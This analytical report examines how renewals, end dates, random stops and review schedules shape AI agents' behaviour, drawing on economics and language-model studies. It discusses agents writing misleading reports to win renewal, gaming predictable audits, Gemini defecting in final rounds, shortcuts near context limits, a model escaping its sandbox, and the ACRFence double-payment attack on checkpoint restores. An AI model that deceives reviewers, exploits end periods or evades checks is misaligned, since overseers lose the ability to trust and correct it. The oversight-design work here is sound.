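People, too, often need someone's approval to continue, so research on them is a useful comparison. The prospect of renewal can improve their conduct. Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) found that Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who could not. Stiroh's *Playing for Keeps* (2007) found a similar effect in American professional basketball, where players performed better in the year before signing a multi-year contract and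 worse afterwards.

Reviewers also favour agents whose work they notice. Healy and Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although preparedness saved far more money. An engineer could make the same mistake by renewing a monitoring agent that fixes dramatic failures instead of one that prevents them.

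Mayors and athletes care about salaries, careers and reputations, and a language model may have nothing equivalent, so the comparison is less informative about what agents want. The evidence about reviewers carries over better than the evidence about candidates, because a person makes the decision in both cases. A developer that keeps the agents whose users renew them could also select for behavior that wins renewals, even if no agent aims to win them.

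### Changing the renewal decision

A fixed final date reduces what the agent can gain from all later renewals, as the table shows, but it doesn't remove the motive for influence that takes little effort. With four further terms, a misleading sentence that raises the chance of renewal by 0.05 is still worth 29 hours of work. A final date also does little if the agent regards its successor as a continuation of itself and expects the company to appoint one automatically.

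Companies can instead rely on evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as error logs, customer complaints and a random sample of its repairs. Suppose a false report raises the chance of renewal from 0.90 to 0.95 if nobody detects it, and ends the mandate if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, lying improves the agent's chance of renewal only if 0.95 × (1 − d) is greater than 0.90, so a detection rate above about 5.3% removes the incentive to lie. The value of a renewal cancels out, so this threshold is the same whether the agent expects two more terms or a hundred. The threat of losing renewal doesn't deter lying in the agent's last term, when there is no renewal to lose.

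The agent must also be unable to predict or control the checks. Su points out that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them. If three independent checks each catch half of all false claims, one in eight gets through. But if all three rely on the agent's own summary, they may miss the same claims, and up to half could get through.

A reviewer who doesn't work with the agent has had no chance to get into the habit of approving it. If reviewers also rotate, the agent gains much less from building trust. In the unlimited case, the gain falls from ten terms towards the half term that a single decision is worth. But an outsider knows less about the job and may refuse good agents or miss subtle faults. The company could have the engineer decide whether the release still needs watching and an outsider judge how well the watcher has done. The engineer's decision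 would then depend mostly on facts that the watcher can't change.

Starting each term with a fresh instance removes the benefit of continuing for an agent that cares only about its own run, but an agent that cares about the project still gains if the next instance receives the same mandate and the agent's notes. According to Su's theory, ending continuity could also reduce effort where checks are weak, but he found almost no such loss in his experiments.

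Whichever of these a company adopts, the engineer must be able to refuse renewal without endangering the release. She could hand the watcher's job to a colleague or another program for one day each month. This would show her whether anyone else can maintain its repairs before she has to decide on Friday whether to renew it.

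## What happens when an agent knows its end date

Suppose the company tells the release watcher that this week is its last. The engineer can no longer reward good work with another week or punish a false report by refusing one. If the watcher behaved well only to win renewal, it now has no reason to. Economists call this the last-period problem, and it can spread back to earlier weeks.

### How a known ending undoes cooperation

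The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. In a laboratory experiment, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paid students by these points:

| Your choice | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
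|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 51 | 22 |
| Defect | 63 | 39 |

For the watcher, cooperating might mean careful work and honest reports. The engineer might cooperate by letting it make repairs without checking each one.

If both players know they will play eight rounds, both defect in round eight, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does (63 instead of 51 if the other cooperates, 39 instead of 22 if the other defects). In round seven, each expects the other to defect in round eight regardless, so cooperating brings no later benefit and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 312 points, although each would have had 408 if both had always cooperated. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves the equivalent result for a game in which one player at a time decides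 whether to pay a cost to help another.

Cooperation can survive if there is no known last round. Let p be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. Your expected totals are:

Always cooperating: 51/(1 − p)

Defecting from now on: 63 + 39p/(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is 0.5 or more. Embrey and colleagues also ran a version with a stronger temptation to defect, in which a player earns 87 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by cooperating with a defector. In that version, p has to be at least 0.75 for cooperating to be as good.

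### Doubt about the other player

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that the conclusions of backward induction can look strange. In his chain-store paradox, a company has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. The company can then share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the company shares. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the company shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival expects this and opens a shop, and the company never fights. Selten accepted the logic but thought a sensible company would fight early rivals to deter later ones.

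Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, replied that uncertainty about each other's options, motives or behaviour can explain why players cooperate even when both know which round is last. As a simplified example, suppose your partner in the eight-round game either cooperates until you defect or always defects. Cooperating until they defect earns you 72 points more than always defecting against the first kind of partner and 17 points less against the second. It is therefore the better choice if you think there is more than about a 19% chance that your partner is the first kind. In a four-round game, the gain shrinks to 24 points and the required chance rises to about 41%.

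You would do better still by cooperating for seven rounds and defecting in the eighth. A selfish player can therefore behave exactly like a cooperative one until near the end, and a principal who has seen only the early rounds can't tell them apart. If an agent knows that its eleventh week is its last, a good record over the first ten is weak evidence of how it will behave in that week.

### People in games of known length

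Embrey and colleagues had students play up to thirty games, with partners reassigned at random after each, and told them how many rounds each game would last.

| Game | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
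| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Four rounds, mild temptation | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Contrary to what backward induction predicts, the students didn't defect from the start, but very few cooperated in the last round. In the eight-round games, they learned to cooperate early and defect late. With the mild temptation, the point at which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games they played.

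Longer games seem to produce more cooperation mainly because they leave more to gain from cooperating. The second and third rows of the table help test this against another explanation, that people can't reason back through eight steps. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating was equally risky in both games, with the same 41% threshold, and first-round cooperation was about equally common.

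Embrey and colleagues also estimated how each student learned, then simulated 1,000 games. In the most cooperative version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a very long time, while cooperation in the eighth round fell to about 1%. Training an AI model on many runs with known endings may give it the same kind of experience, so its end-of-term behaviour could get worse even if its early behaviour improves.

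### Officials in their last term

Term limits for politicians offer evidence with higher stakes. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor couldn't stand again. They also concluded that state income fell in those terms. In 2003 they repeated the analysis with later data and found that the effect on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared.

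*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers an explanation. Many states had replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit, so more of the governors in their last term had already won re-election. These governors lacked an incentive to please voters, but voters had removed some of the incompetent ones, and the rest had experience. The paper compares governors within the states that made this change, using first-term governors who couldn't run again as the baseline. First-term governors who could run again taxed and spent 4% to 5% less than the baseline, and growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points higher. Second-term governors who couldn't run again taxed and spent 3% to 4% less than the baseline. Selection and experience therefore made up for most of the lost incentive. A company could get a similar benefit by choosing among several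 agents, but ten copies of one model with the same instructions would give it little to choose from.

However, lower taxes aren't always a sign of effort. In Portugal, *Candid Lame Ducks* found that mayors who couldn't stand for re-election set lower property taxes and spent less than those who could. Its explanation is that the term-limited mayors behaved more truthfully once they had no election to win.

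Other studies measured conduct more directly. Hall's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior* used roughly 780,000 bills from US state legislatures with term limits. Legislators who could no longer seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less in committees and missed more votes, but showed little sign of shifting their political positions. In Chile, a reform unexpectedly barred a third of mayors from re-election midway through their terms. Julia Hélie found that this increased discretionary, opaque purchasing, which she treats as a sign of misuse. The Chilean case is the closest to an agent that learns its end date partway through a job, because the same mayors stayed in office and only their prospect of re-election changed.

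The lost incentive had different effects in different places, including less work, more misuse of money and more candour. An end date seems to bring out whatever behaviour the prospect of re-election was restraining. In its last week, the release watcher still has reason to report its mistakes if it does so to keep the engineer informed, but not if its only reason was that hiding them might prevent its renewal.

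*Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* concludes in favour of limits because an official who can win only one more term has less to gain by pretending to share voters' aims, so voters learn more about the official before deciding whether to re-elect them. A cap on renewals might similarly make an agent's early conduct more informative.

### Language models in games with an end

Language models respond to a known last round in very different ways. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Each prompt gave the rules and the history of play and asked for the next move, following the design of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2023). In the ten-round cooperation games, which included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt stated the number of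 rounds.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Later rounds | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | Above 54% through round 9 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | Gradual decline | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change is what one would expect from a player that builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. The wording of its written reasoning changed at the same point, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Claude Opus 4.6 may mostly have been retaliating by round ten, so its decline may not be an end effect. It played against fixed programs, some of which always defect, and it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated but only 4.5% after an opponent defected.

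Affonso ran each of the most capable models only once for each combination of game and opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Results for one version may also be a poor guide to the next. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

A model can also react to the kind of ending without reasoning backwards from it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. Its choices didn't depend on how close the last round was, so the paper attributes the difference to a learned association with the type of game. Smaller models behaved the same way under both endings.

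In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, depending on the tournament. At 75%, Google's Gemini switched to constant defection and mentioned the short future in 146 of the 148 explanations examined. OpenAI's model mentioned it in only 3 of 10. In one of those 3, the model acknowledged the 75% chance of ending but cooperated to try to build trust. With either set of the students' payoffs, a 25% chance of continuing is too low to make cooperation worthwhile, so Gemini's defection was the more calculating response.

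These are short games with abstract options, and no model had a job to finish. They show that some models can exploit a last round, but not how often an agent would do so at work.

### Hurried finishing

Coding agents have shown another kind of end effect. In September 2025, Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* described how the new Anthropic model behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent. When the model estimated that it was nearing the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete although it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

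Cognition first put a reminder not to finish early at the start of the prompt. That wasn't enough, so it added another at the end. Switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens worked well, and the model then behaved as though it had plenty of room.

This differs from a strategic end effect, in which the agent exploits nobody being able to respond afterwards. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned a habit of wrapping up when its context looks nearly full. It may also have been budgeting sensibly from a wrong estimate of the room it had left, since an agent that is short of room should finish quickly. Under either explanation, it need not have thought about what would happen after the task.

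An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying how much context the agent believes it has left and, separately, whether anyone will check or continue its work. If hurrying is a habit, the agent would hurry whenever its context seemed nearly full, even if a fresh session was about to take over with complete notes. A strategic agent would work normally in that case, but might cut corners with plenty of context left if its mandate ended in an hour and nobody would check the result. Cognition's trick changed only how much context the agent seemed to have, and the behaviour went away, which counts against a strategic explanation.

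Cognition published no rates, so it's unclear how often the model finished early. Current models may not have this problem. *Working at the frontier*, a later Anthropic customer story, describes Cognition trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. That suggests the problem has eased, but the story is promotional and doesn't measure the problem.

### Judging the work after the term

A principal can try to restore the missing incentive by checking the work after the agent has finished. In Brazilian towns with local media or public prosecutors, Ferraz and Finan found little difference in corruption between mayors who could run again and mayors who couldn't. The risk of being found out apparently restrained mayors even when they couldn't run again. The prospect of re-election also did less to reduce violations that voters were unlikely to notice.

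Unlike a former mayor, who can still be prosecuted, a finished agent has nothing to lose unless it cares about something that continues, such as the project or later versions of itself. The company can still use the findings from a check a week after the end to choose its next agent, and the developer can use them in training. The check also catches bad repairs, whatever caused them, which helps if someone is ready to undo them.

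### Narrowing permissions before the end

Reducing what an agent can gain by misbehaving weakens its incentive to defect as its end date approaches. In the strong-temptation game, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 36 points once and loses 12 in each later round in which both players would have cooperated. Defecting therefore leaves the player worse off if more than three such rounds remain. With the mild temptation, the gain is 12 points, so defecting leaves the player worse off if more than one such round remains. If permissions are so narrow that defecting gains nothing, a player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect even in the last round.

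A company could apply this to an eight-day mandate:

| Days | Permissions | Gain from defecting | Cost in later days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Broad | 36 | At least 48 |
| 5–6 | Ordinary repairs | 12 | At least 24 |
| 7–8 | Reading logs and writing notes | None | At most 12 |

The watcher's permissions have to narrow gradually. If it kept its broad permissions through day seven and lost them all on day eight, day seven would become the new last day, and defecting then would gain 36 points and cost at most 12.

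The schedule assumes the agent still values the last two days, so it has something to lose on day six. It also assumes the engineer notices a defection and responds. If the watcher can write to the code on day four, it can leave behind something that acts on day nine, so the company still has to inspect the watcher's changes.

### Requiring a handover

A required handover makes the agent explain its work while the principal can still ask questions. The handover has a last-period problem too, because an agent with no future has little to gain from helping its successor. The engineer can therefore have the successor work from the notes for a day before the watcher's mandate ends, and accept the handover only if the trial succeeds.

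An agent may write poor notes even when it cooperates. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote summaries unprompted, especially near the end of its context, and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes in place of its own memory system, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, because the model couldn't predict what it would need later. A handover form with fixed fields for the original instructions, unfinished repairs and known faults would help.

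A handover can also give the outgoing agent a stake in what follows. Italian mayors may serve only two terms, but they can hand over to a deputy who stands for election. *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending* (Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement to study how incentives affect mayors. A mayor who wants the deputy to win has a reason to govern well to the end. But an agent that wants its successor to continue its project might also leave instructions the engineer wouldn't approve, so she should choose the successor and read the agent's notes.

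### Hiding the end or making it random

If agents stop cooperating because they know which round is last, a principal could keep that information secret. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran prisoner's dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds but told the models only the current round number. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The paper first compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection, but later corrected the comparison because that prediction assumes that players know when the game will end. The result is consistent with a hidden end preventing a last-round collapse in cooperation, but the test had no group with an announced end for comparison.

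Hiding an end date from a working agent is harder. The watcher may be able to read the expiry time in its token or its mandate, and if every earlier watcher stopped on a Friday, it may find that pattern in its notes. An agent that doesn't know when it will stop also can't prepare a handover in time. A shutdown timer works only if the agent knows the current step and the deadline, so a designer can't combine it with a hidden end date.

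A random end needs no secrecy. The harness could draw a number each night and stop the agent if the draw goes against it, and the agent could know the odds without ever knowing that today is its last day. But a random end restores the open future that a fixed date was supposed to remove. With the students' payoffs, the odds have these effects:

| Chance of continuing after each day | Average number of further days | Does cooperating pay with a mild temptation? | Does cooperating pay with a strong temptation? |
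|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | No | No |
| 50% | 1 | Breaks even | No |
| 75% | 3 | Yes | Breaks even |
| 90% | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 99% | 99 | Yes | Yes |

An agent that expects further days has a reason to behave well, but it also has more to lose if someone shuts it down. At 99%, the watcher has a strong reason to behave well and an equally strong reason to protect its position. At 25%, it has little reason to do either, which is roughly the situation in which Gemini started to defect.

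Narrower permissions ease this conflict. If they cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 63 points to 55, the gain over cooperating falls from 12 points to 4, and cooperating is worthwhile once the chance of continuing reaches 25% instead of 50%. The principal can then lower that chance to keep the agent's expected future short without making misbehaviour attractive.

A principal could also combine random stops with a final date. With a 90% chance of continuing each day and a limit of thirty days, the agent would run for 9.6 days on average and reach the thirtieth day less than 5% of the time. Backward induction still applies in theory, because both sides know the run cannot continue past day thirty. But if agents behave at all like the students, misconduct would mostly occur in the last few days before the limit, which few runs would reach.

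The draw must take place where the agent can't influence it, and at a point where stopping is safe. If the draw results in a stop while the watcher is halfway through a repair, the harness should let it finish or undo the repair first.

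## What the limits cost in useful work

Stopping the release watcher at a safe point avoids half-finished repairs, but it still has costs. The next run has to work out what the last one was doing, the engineer may have to decide whether there should be a next run, and a new fault may go unrepaired while she decides. The costs differ from one limit to another:

| Limit | Work lost or repeated | A person's time | Delay | What it can make impossible |
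|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed mandate | Any batch of repairs cut off partway | Deciding whether to renew | Until someone renews | Jobs longer than the maximum term |
| Expiring credential | The request in progress | None, if software refreshes it | Seconds, or hours if a person must reissue it | A single transfer that outlasts the key |
| Session reset | Reasoning the agent hasn't saved | Repeating instructions | Minutes spent rereading files | Work that needs more context than one session holds |
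| Memory expiry | Investigations the agent has to redo | Explaining things again | The length of the new investigation | Noticing a fault that recurs every two months |
| Approval gate | Work that is out of date by the time of approval | Reading the request and deciding | Until someone answers | Urgent repairs at night |

Many agents never run long enough for a daily or weekly limit to matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Time limits therefore reduce useful work most for the minority of agents that work for hours or days without help.

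### Work lost when a run is cut off

Suppose a task takes 20 hours of continuous work. If the agent saves nothing, any session limit shorter than 20 hours makes the task impossible, because every session starts from the beginning. If it saves its progress but needs 20 minutes at the start of each new session to reread its files, the limits have these effects:

| Session limit | Sessions needed | Total running time |
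|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 hours |
| 8 hours | 3 | 20 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 | 29 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Never finishes | No limit |

An eight-hour limit barely increases the running time, while a one-hour limit increases it by nearly half. With a 20-minute limit, the agent spends every session after the first entirely on rereading.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how losing earlier results increases the number of model calls an agent makes. In a calculation with n intermediate results, where later steps need the earlier results in a scrambled order, the number of calls grows in proportion to n²/(C + S) + n. Here C is the number of results that fit in the agent's context and S the number that fit in its outside storage. With 1,000 results, room for 50 in the context and no storage, the expression comes to 21,000.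 With storage for all 1,000, it falls to about 2,000. This calculation is unusually hard for an agent that loses results, so most tasks would be affected less.

Keeping everything in the context is also expensive. In a chain of 100 steps that each produce 1,000 tokens, an agent that rereads the whole history at every step reads about five million tokens. If each step needs only the previous result, passing on just that result cuts the total to about 100,000. A reset can therefore save money if it preserves what the next step needs, but as the experiments on memory showed, it is hard to know in advance what the next step will need.

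Some achievements may depend on long uninterrupted runs. OpenAI credits the model it built for such runs with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with shorter runs that pass on notes, so we can't tell from it whether the length was necessary. Long runs also give an agent time to do things nobody wants. The same model needed an hour to find the weakness it used to escape its sandbox during the programming contest. A half-hour limit might have prevented the escape, but only if the next session didn't resume the search.

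### Review as the bottleneck

Every renewal and approval also takes a reviewer's time, and software companies already have too little of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

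To estimate the effect of AI tools on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adopting them, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. Reviewing didn't keep up:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
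| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They point out that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems.

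The company studied set no cap on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, so it probably gained more from AI than most companies would. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the review figures are trends within one company, with no comparison group. The study also measured code review, not the renewal of agents' mandates. But it does show how one company kept up when agents' output grew faster than the number of people checking it, which was mainly by moving reviews to software.

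Studies of public code repositories show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review and that AI agents did much of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors who ran fleets of agents. The rate for fleet operators was only about 50% in early 2024, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

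Checking AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review than human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company, where the extra delay came with more comments but no more rounds of revision.

### How often to review an agent

If reviews are too frequent, the engineer spends her time on them, and if they are too rare, mistakes go on for too long. A simple formula finds the balance. Let c be the cost of one review, and let T be the time between reviews. Suppose that t hours after a review, the agent causes an expected loss of h · t per hour, because it has had t hours in which to go wrong without anyone noticing. The loss between two reviews then adds up to hT²/2. Adding the cost of the review and dividing by T gives the average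 cost per hour:

c/T + hT/2

The first part falls as reviews become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/h)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review takes the engineer five minutes. New faults start once every 100 hours on average, and each wastes ten minutes of work per hour until the next review. Then h is 10/100 = 0.1 minutes per hour, per hour.

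| Time between reviews | Cost of reviewing, per hour | Cost of mistakes, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 0.05 minutes | 5.05 minutes |
| 5 hours | 1 minute | 0.25 minutes | 1.25 minutes |
| 10 hours | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 20 hours | 0.25 minutes | 1 minute | 1.25 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.05 minutes | 5 minutes | 5.05 minutes |

The best interval is ten hours, but the engineer doesn't need to match it exactly, because reviewing twice or half as often adds only 25% to the total loss. The best review frequency rises with the square root of the fault rate, so if faults start four times as often, she should review the agent only twice as often.

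Computer engineers have long used a similar square-root rule, named after Young and Daly, to decide how often to save the state of a long calculation. Zhao and colleagues derived a version for language-model agents that accounts for the work an agent must redo after a failed check, and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. Their version correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every price they set for a check. However, a program did the checking, so the test doesn't show whether the rule works when the checkers are people who may be tired or distracted.

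In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to choose when an agent should pause for a check, based on how often each step succeeds and how long users take to find and correct a mistake. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, most of which contained planted mistakes. Checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. Most of the saving came from having less work to redo.

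Checks during the task shortened it by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. The mistakes were planted, which probably made checks look more useful than they would be with a more reliable agent.

### Where the formula fails

The formula applies only to losses that a later review can stop. If the watcher has a one in 10,000 chance each hour of deleting a database that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild, that adds an expected loss of six minutes per hour, six times the total at the best interval. Reviewing every five minutes wouldn't reduce this loss, because the database would already be gone. Only an approval gate, a narrower permission or a backup would help. The average also understates the danger if the company couldn't survive losing the database.

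The formula also assumes that every review catches every fault. If the engineer catches only half of them, the expected loss from mistakes triples, and the best interval falls from 10 hours to 5.8. But if she misses faults because she reviews too often, as the evidence on approval fatigue suggests, shortening the interval would make the problem worse. In another experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to find them.

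She may not have enough time either. Reviewing each of twenty watchers every ten hours, with all of them running day and night, would take 28 hours of her week. If she can spare only ten, she can review each one every 28 hours, which raises the total loss from one minute per hour to about 1.6. Less frequent reviews would also make sense if the agent had to stop during each one. If the company lost the equivalent of 15 more minutes of her time at each stop, the best interval would double to 20 hours.

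An agent may also behave better shortly before a review. If the engineer judges how often it goes wrong from its most recent work, she will underestimate h and leave the agent alone for too long. She could avoid this by timing reviews at random, so that one is equally likely at any moment. But random timing leaves some very long gaps, which raises the minimum loss from 1 minute per hour to about 1.4. Or she could keep the ten-hour schedule and examine a random sample of the agent's work from the whole period, provided the agent can't edit the record.

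### Uniform and graded limits

A company can give every agent the same limits or vary them with the risk of the work, the agent's record and how easily someone could undo its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends varying human oversight with risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown itself reliable.

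Suppose the watcher edits help pages, where h is 0.025, and payment code, where h is 0.4. If each review takes five minutes, the engineer should check the help pages every 20 hours and the payment code every 5 hours, for a total loss of 2.5 minutes per hour. The best single schedule, checking both about every seven hours, would lose 2.9 minutes per hour, so grading the schedule by risk saves about a seventh. Grading saves time only if the reviews are separate jobs, because a single schedule would lose only 2.1 minutes per hour if she could review both together in five minutes. The stronger reason to grade is that some actions need a person's approval whatever the schedule.

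Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, had a second model check an agent's work on 300 software bugs every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Working alone, the agent had fixed 145 of the bugs and failed to fix 155. Of those 155, it fixed 37 with checks every 3 steps and 22 with checks every 15. Of the other 145, it still fixed at least 128 at every interval, and spacing the checks further apart cut token use by a third.

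Nobody knows in advance which group a new task will belong to. Cadence therefore lengthens the interval between checks each time a check finds no serious problem, up to a maximum, and returns to the shortest interval when a check finds one. The agent fixed 76 more of the 300 bugs with Cadence than it did working alone. That result includes the benefit of the second model's advice, so it doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

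*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose record was hard to interpret. The agent failed to open a file because it used the wrong path, although it had already found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had read the code containing that step. A supervisor who saw the first mistake would have to decide whether it was a slip or a sign of trouble.

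A record also covers only what the agent has done so far. Repairing 50 small faults shows little about how an agent would handle a large one, and an agent that behaves well until it gains more freedom would earn the longest unsupervised periods. If the company installs a new model under the same name, the old record shouldn't count.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second gave better clues about which of its answers to doubt.

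*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that attention should go to consequential changes that are hard to reverse, cases with high uncertainty and actions that affect people other than the user. It also points out that reducing supervision moves the work of checking elsewhere. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions need confirmation, keep evidence during the run and repair any damage afterwards. A uniform time limit suits the work less well, but it is much easier to set up and nobody can get around it by miscategorizing an action.

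**Position in the task.** When an agent writes a report or builds a website, each review takes longer than the last because there is more to read. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that under their assumptions the gaps between reviews should then stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. If reading cost nothing, nearly even gaps would be best. They tested this on ten website projects, each built in ten stages with up to three reviews:

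| Stages followed by a review | Reading cost | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

The even schedule (2, 5 and 8) cost 50% more than the best one and produced nearly the same quality. Late reviews cost the most and helped less, probably because the agent had already built most of the site on wrong assumptions. Language models played both the reviewer and the judge, and with only ten projects, the small differences in quality could be due to chance. The result also comes from projects where work accumulates. The engineer can review the release watcher's repairs in week ten without rereading those from week one, so she has less reason to lengthen the gaps between reviews.

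### Making a cut cheaper

An agent loses less work when a time limit stops it if its harness saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which it can resume. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how two common toolkits for building agents handle checkpoints. LangGraph saves the conversation, the intermediate results and the list of pending steps. When a run resumes, LangGraph keeps everything up to the chosen checkpoint and repeats the later steps, including any actions they take. By default, CrewAI saves a checkpoint each time a task finishes and doesn't repeat tasks it has recorded as complete.

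Letting agents return to an earlier point can also improve their results. In *AgentRewind* (2026), agents that could do so succeeded in 69 runs where agents that carried on failed, and the reverse happened in 6 runs.

A written handover is easier for a person to read than a checkpoint, but it leaves more out. *Business Arena* (2026), which tests agents running businesses in a simulated market, found that restoring an agent's exact state required the exact context it had been working from, as well as its logs and files. A good handover may be enough for the release watcher, since its work is mostly separate repairs.

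A handover also saves the engineer time. If a clear summary cuts her review from 5 minutes to 75 seconds, the best interval between reviews falls from ten hours to five, and the total time lost halves to 30 seconds per hour. This assumes the summary doesn't come only from the agent.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done outside its own system. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. An agent pays someone who also controls one of its tools. After the payment goes through, the payee makes the tool crash, and the harness restores the agent to a point before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. A harness could prevent this by recording each reference number outside the state it restores and using the same number for any retry.

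Old permissions can return in the same way. *ACRFence* cites a report that single-use tokens in a password-storage system became valid again after someone restored a saved copy. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a design that avoids this. When someone starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint, the system rechecks its permissions and removes any that have expired or been revoked.

### How resumable work lengthens the operating span

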